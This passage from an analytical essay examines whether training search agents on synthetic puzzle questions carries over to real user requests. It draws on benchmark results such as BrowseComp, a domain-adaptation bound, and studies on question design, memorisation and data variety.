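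Training on synthetic questions doesn't always lead to needlessly long searches, though. In the comparison by Pandit and colleagues, the model trained on ProgSearch searched less than the one trained on ASearcher and did better.

### Skills that a reference answer can't reward

The skills an agent practices directly on puzzles seem to carry over best: continuing after a failed search, using search tools, and breaking a problem into parts. Lan and colleagues tested the last skill by turning off SearchSwarm's ability to delegate to helpers. Working alone in a single context, it scored 52.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5% for Tongyi DeepResearch. Every trajectory in SearchSwarm's training data had included the delegation tool, so the agent must have learned something more general than when to call a helper.

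Supervised fine-tuning improved the larger QUEST agent on most benchmarks with checkable answers, but lowered its score on BrowseComp-Plus, where it could use only a search tool. *QUEST* reports that the agent had become more likely to call tools that weren't available.

Training on puzzles gives an agent no practice in asking what somebody means, and may discourage it. Suppose an agent responds to a vague clue by asking for clarification. Nobody replies, so the attempt ends without a correct answer and gets no reward. If other attempts at the same question succeed, the usual formula gives this one a negative advantage, and the agent becomes less likely to ask again. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't teach the agent to ask either, because developers keep only trajectories that end in the reference answer.

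Puzzles also give an agent no practice in weighing preferences, because their answers don't depend on who is asking. The answer "83rd minute" is correct for everyone, while the best monitor depends on the person's desk, budget and eyesight. An agent trained on puzzles learns to treat each detail in a question as a clue to a hidden fact, but in a real request, some details are firm requirements, some are mild preferences, and some don't matter.

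The reward also doesn't usually depend on how well the agent writes. WebExplorer's agent, for instance, earns points only for a correct answer and the right format. SearchSwarm shows that developers can partly make up for this by requiring explanations in the trajectories, but those explanations justify a single fact and don't have to help a reader choose between two reasonable options.

An agent may still have these abilities from its earlier, more general training. To find out whether training on puzzles weakens them, researchers would have to test the same model before and after that training, using requests that are incomplete, depend on preferences or need only a quick answer. The report benchmarks come closer to testing this than BrowseComp does. DeepResearch Bench's developers studied users' queries, but a system that writes a long report for every request could do well on their benchmark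 and still annoy most of its users.

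## What limits the gains from further fine-tuning

Some researchers think that training on more puzzles will help less and less because puzzles are so unlike what people ask. Others have traced agents' limits to training questions that have shortcuts, cover too few subjects, or are no longer the right difficulty for the agent, none of which has much to do with realism. These explanations call for different remedies, although several could be true at once.

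### What a gain on puzzles is worth

Suppose 5% of the requests an agent receives are like puzzles, and further training raises its success on those by 20 points. If s is the share of puzzle-like requests, g the gain on them, and c the fraction of that gain that carries over to everything else, then

overall gain = s × g + (1 − s) × c × g

A 20-point gain on 5% of requests improves the agent by one point overall if none of the gain carries over to the other 95%. If a tenth carries over, those other requests improve by two points, which adds 1.9 points overall.

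| Carryover | Change on the other 95% of requests | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Slight harm | −1 | 0.05 |
| None | 0 | 1.0 |
| A tenth | +2 | 2.9 |
| A quarter | +5 | 5.8 |
| A half | +10 | 10.5 |

The overall benefit depends far more on how much of the gain on puzzles carries over to ordinary requests than on the size of that gain. If training makes the agent even one point worse at ordinary requests, perhaps because it searches for too long, almost all of the benefit disappears. A method that didn't improve the agent on puzzles would match the 2.9 points if it made the agent about three points better at ordinary requests.

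Published scores allow a rough estimate of the carryover. After training on FORT's questions, the smallest agent in *FORT-Searcher* gained 21.2 points on BrowseComp and 4.6 points on WideSearch, which asks for many facts of the same kind, so the carryover was 22%. The largest agent gained 20.4 and 11.8 points, a carryover of 58%. In the invented example, those rates would produce overall gains of about 5 and 12 points.

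These carryover estimates are probably too high for requests in general, since WideSearch answers are still facts that can be checked. The true carryover to WideSearch may be higher than estimated, though, because the team used software that clears the context when it fills up on BrowseComp but not on WideSearch. Without that software, training raised BrowseComp scores by only 5.3 to 18.9 points, depending on the model.

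### A bound from learning theory

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, studied the general problem of training on one kind of example and being tested on another. For a classifier h, which sorts examples into two classes, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

S is the source of the training examples, and T is the target, where the classifier will be used. In this case, S would be puzzles and T would be the questions people ask.

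The term ε_S(h) is the classifier's error rate on the source, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target. More training on puzzles reduces only ε_S(h).

The divergence term, ½ d(S, T), measures how much the source and target examples differ in ways that matter to the classifiers under consideration. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of those classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on source examples and how often it disagrees on target examples. It is never larger than the total variation distance between the source and the target. For example, two agents might solve the same puzzles, but only one of them asks what people mean when a request is unclear. A developer who saw only their puzzle scores would have no reason to prefer either, although users would quickly notice the difference.

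The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on source and target. It is large when the two require different responses to similar inputs. For example, a vague phrase in a puzzle calls for more searching, but in a request it may call for asking the user a question. A capable model can probably tell a puzzle from a request and respond accordingly, so λ may be small for search agents.

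If the source error is 10%, the divergence term 30% and λ 5%, the target error is at most 45%. Halving the source error lowers that limit to 40%, but the target error itself might have been 12% all along and might not change.

The theorem also covers only classifiers that are either right or wrong, whereas a search agent takes dozens of actions and many requests have no single right answer. Nobody knows how to calculate the divergence or λ for a large language model, and for a model flexible enough to behave in almost any way, the divergence could be so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem is useful mainly as a reminder that an agent can have no room left to improve on the source while its error on the target stays high.

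### Better puzzles still make better puzzle solvers

*FORT-Searcher* provides the most direct evidence on question quality. It compares four training sets of 3,000 trajectories each. Three came from a pool of six open datasets and differed in the average number of searches per trajectory. The fourth came from FORT's own questions, which are designed to resist shortcuts, and its average matched the highest of the other three. The starting model, the teacher that produced the trajectories, the search tools and the training method were the same for all four.

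| Source of trajectories | Average searches | Round in which the answer first appears | Answer before evidence | BrowseComp score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six open datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 8.7% | 55.7 |
| Six open datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 13.4% | 59.7 |
| Six open datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 16.1% | 60.7 |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 9.2% | 63.9 |

Going from 30 searches to 65 added four points, but going from 65 to 100 added only one. Longer searches in the open datasets also had more cases where the agent named the answer before finding it, which may be one reason the gains shrank. FORT's questions added another 3.2 points without more searching.

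BrowseComp has 1,266 questions and the team ran each test once, so the one-point difference means little. The 3.2-point difference amounts to about 40 questions and could still be partly chance, but a separate experiment supports it. The team trained a four-billion-parameter model on questions from three versions of its pipeline. The model scored 61.9 with all the controls against shortcuts, and 58.1 without loops in the graph, rare entities and combined facts. When the team also removed varied sources, less selective facts and obfuscation, it scored 54.9.

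So seven points depended on how the team designed its puzzles, none of which were realistic. This is good evidence that flawed puzzles were limiting agents' scores on BrowseComp. It is weak evidence on whether training on realistic questions would help agents more with ordinary requests, because the training and test questions had the same format.

The amount of data probably matters too. The final version of the small agent was trained on FORT's full set of 40,000 trajectories and scored 74.4, although differences in the test setup may explain some of the improvement. *SynthAgent* (2025), the method by Wang, Liang and colleagues for websites new to the agent, gives clearer evidence. As the number of synthetic tasks per site rose from 20 to 500, the average success rate rose from about 10.6% to 20.8%, or a little over two points per doubling on average. Performance on a map site peaked at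 40% of the data, but on two other sites it kept improving up to the full amount.

### What the model already knows

*LiveBrowseComp* proposes a different explanation, that agents have learned to check remembered answers more than to discover new ones. With no search tools and four attempts at each question, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once, and the lowest-scoring model answered 20.4%.

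The researchers also left the search tool on but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models that had averaged 26.1% from memory now averaged 6.2%. When their searches failed, they evidently abandoned answers they could have given from memory. In normal searches, more than half of their queries came from the model's own suggestions rather than from something it had read. When supporting evidence appeared, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

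To limit the role of memory, the researchers had people write 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. The facts came from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. Every model answered fewer than 2% of the questions from memory. With search tools, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp according to the paper's abstract, but the detailed results show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of 28.6 across 11 models.

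People who tried both sets solved 30% of BrowseComp's questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. The new questions were therefore not much harder for people, who had to search for the answers in both sets. This supports the memory explanation, but the results for individual models fit it less well.

| Model | Answered from memory (BrowseComp-Plus, four attempts) | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Drop |
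|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| GLM-5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

MiniMax M2.5 answered more than twice as many questions from memory as Kimi-K2.5, but its score fell by only about two points more. For every model except MiniMax, the drop in score was larger than the share of questions it could answer from memory. Partial knowledge may account for some of this, since a model that can't produce the answer may still identify a person or place that leads to it. Recent facts about software flaws and minor sports matches may also suit people better than agents.

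If memory matters this much, some of the rise in BrowseComp scores came from newer models knowing more, and fine-tuning on search trajectories won't add much of that knowledge. Questions about recent events would force agents to practice discovery. They would also be closer to what people ask, since many real requests are about things that have just changed. An improvement after training on them could therefore support either the case for realism or the memory explanation. To separate the two, an experiment would also need equally natural questions about older events.

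### More questions or more kinds of question

Bai and Taymanov (2026), in *WebGym*, describe nearly 300,000 tasks for agents that see web pages as images and operate them by clicking and typing. The test uses only websites that never appear in training. An eight-billion-parameter model solved 26.2% of the test tasks before reinforcement learning. *WebGym* reports the best score it reached under several training conditions:

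| Training tasks | Easy : medium : hard | Best test score |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the domains | 2 : 5 : 3 | 31.0% |
| All domains | 2 : 5 : 3 | 34.5% |
| All domains | Medium only | 35.0% |
| All domains | Easy only | 36.9% |
| All domains | 25 : 5 : 1 | 38.2% |
| All domains, with fewer steps allowed | 25 : 5 : 1 | 42.9% |

Doubling the range of domains added 3.5 points. Favoring hard tasks, which require at least seven facts, was worse than using only easy ones, which require one to three. The best mixture, which the paper calls uniform, was about 81% easy, 16% medium and 3% hard.

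The training method helps explain why hard tasks helped so little. It reinforces the actions in successful attempts and ignores failed ones, so the model learns nothing from a task it never completes. A stronger model might learn more from the hard tasks. The largest improvement came from reducing the step limits for the three difficulty levels from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30. The step limits were the problem when the agent leveled off at 38.2%, though a team could easily have blamed the tasks.

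The results of a much larger experiment also favor variety. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models at Apple on different selections from 458,752 synthetic tasks. The tasks took place in 64 invented apps, such as a shop with its own products, customers and orders. The selections could differ in the number of apps, the number of tasks per app, and the number of databases in which the same task appeared.

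As the number of tasks grew, adding apps and databases became more useful than writing more tasks for the same apps. Szot and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts an agent's score from the make-up of its training data, and tested it on the training runs that used the most computing power. Its average error was 0.029 on their normalized score, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

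These agents used apps instead of searching the web, so the finding may not apply to search agents. If it does, drawing another 10,000 puzzles from the same graph of Wikipedia facts is like writing more tasks for the same app, while adding new sources, answer forms and reasons for searching is more like adding new apps. This variety could come from real requests, but it doesn't have to.

In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with a search agent. A model wrote questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles. The questions required five skills: finding one fact, combining several conditions, listing and counting, checking one source against another, and calculating. One question was whether a Chinese brand of milk powder for students contains sucrose and, if so, how much. The researchers then deleted each question's source article from their local copy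 of the web, so the agent had to find the answer elsewhere.

Adding these questions to ordinary multi-hop questions raised the score on GAIA from 58.7% to 66.8% and on Xbench-DeepSearch from 66.3% to 71.0%. A parent might ask the milk powder question, so realism could explain part of the gain. But the new questions also made the training set more varied and possibly larger, and Qu and colleagues didn't test these factors separately.

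### When an agent stops improving

A plateau in training isn't always permanent. In the same project, the agent's GAIA score leveled off at 64.7% during the first stage of reinforcement learning. By then the agent was solving the easy questions every time and failing the hard ones every time, so its attempts at any one question all had the same result. Qu and colleagues then resumed training with new questions that the improved agent got right between one and seven times out of eight, and the score rose to 68.3%.

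The researchers also allowed longer attempts in the second stage, which may have contributed to the improvement. If they used the usual set of 103 text questions from GAIA, the improvement amounts to fewer than four questions. Still, the result fits the arithmetic of group attempts, and progress resumed without making the questions more realistic.

Training mainly on difficult puzzles also causes problems. *DeepDive* (2025) trained an agent this way and penalized redundant searches, but reports that the agent still searched too much. It also reports that its questions were much easier than BrowseComp's, so difficult training data can be too hard for everyday use and still too easy for the benchmark.

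The teacher model can also limit the gains. The largest FORT-Searcher agent learned only by imitating DeepSeek-V4-Pro and scored 83.3% on BrowseComp, close to its teacher's 84.4%. More trajectories from that teacher would probably raise this score little, whatever the questions were like. Reinforcement learning can go further because it rewards any approach that works. LiteResearcher's agent scored 55.6% on GAIA after imitation alone and 71.3% after reinforcement learning, slightly above the 70.9% of its teacher, Tongyi DeepResearch.

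But reinforcement learning needs many searches. LiteResearcher's run made 73.2 million tool calls, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 on commercial services. It avoided that cost by using a local collection of about 32 million web pages. Chen, Faria and colleagues did the same in *DR Tulu 2* for questions about general web search, finance and science. Training with live search raised a small agent's average score from 27.5 to 35.4, while training on stored pages raised it to 38.2. The search fees were $4,548 for live search and $17.52 for stored pages. For a team without much money, the cost of searches during training may be a tighter limit than the kind of question used.

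### A benchmark with little room left

As Du and colleagues recount, even the most advanced models struggled to pass 10% on BrowseComp in April 2025. By March 2026, more than ten had passed 50%. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, had these systems at the top in October 2026:

| System | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (four agents) | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% |
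| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |

The tracker also lists a score of 93.3% for Claude Mythos 5 when several agents work together, but ranks it by its single-agent score of 88.0%. Only 1.8 points, or about 23 questions, separate the five systems in the table.

There may be even less room for improvement than the scores suggest. If about 5% of BrowseComp's questions have faulty answers, as FineVerify found in its sample from BrowseComp-Plus, an agent that made no mistakes would score around 95%. An agent at 50% that halved its avoidable errors would then reach 72.5%, but one at 91.5% would reach only 93.25%, a gain that would be hard to distinguish from luck.

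OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a BrowseComp score 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, while the score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. Someone who looked only at BrowseComp would think the two models were nearly equal. But the benchmarks measure different skills, so the AutomationBench gain doesn't prove that search improved by more than BrowseComp shows.

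Scores can also rise without further training. *Argus* (2026) runs several searchers in parallel and combines their evidence. Its accuracy rose steadily as the searchers processed more text, reaching 86.2% in the largest configuration. Steel.dev lists 78.6% for Qwen3.5-397B when software discards the full context and starts again, and 69.0% with a simpler way of condensing it. This 9.6-point difference is larger than any between FORT's four training sets.

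Puzzles that the agent almost always solves are also poor training material. If it had a 91.5% chance of solving each question, all eight attempts would succeed on 49% of questions, which would then provide no training signal. That share would be higher if difficulty varied between questions at the same average success rate.

Developers can write harder puzzles but have trouble checking them. When the agent in training is almost as good as the agent doing the checking, few questions remain that the checker can confirm and the trainee still sometimes gets wrong. People could verify the questions the checker can't, at much greater cost. Developers could also train on tasks graded with rubrics, since an agent that always finds the right facts can still write reports of different quality.

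### The untested alternative

The case for realism would be much stronger if a study had trained one agent on puzzles and another on an equal number of real requests, with everything else the same, but a brief search found none. *SearchArt* argues that the unstated assumptions and competing goals in users' questions are valuable for training, but its results come from a mixture of training data. Yamada and colleagues trained on a thousand questions, mostly from search logs, and mainly improved how their agent wrote. DR Tulu was also trained on logged requests, but it has no matching version trained on puzzles. The tasks in *QUEST* are more varied but still synthetic.

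Companies with popular search products could run the experiment because they have the necessary requests. They would need to use the same starting model, number of attempts and computing budget for both agents, and match the two sets of questions for difficulty. Grading is harder to match. If the puzzle agent gets a reliable right-or-wrong reward and the other gets a judge's opinion, any difference between them could come from the rewards as well as the questions. Training a third agent on puzzles, with rubrics that also cover its explanations, would help separate the two effects.

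The test would also have to be much larger than DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 requests. In the invented example at the start, a three-point gain on ordinary requests matched a 20-point gain on puzzles. If agents succeed at about 60% of requests, detecting a three-point difference with reasonable confidence takes roughly 4,200 requests per agent, or somewhat fewer if both agents answer the same ones.
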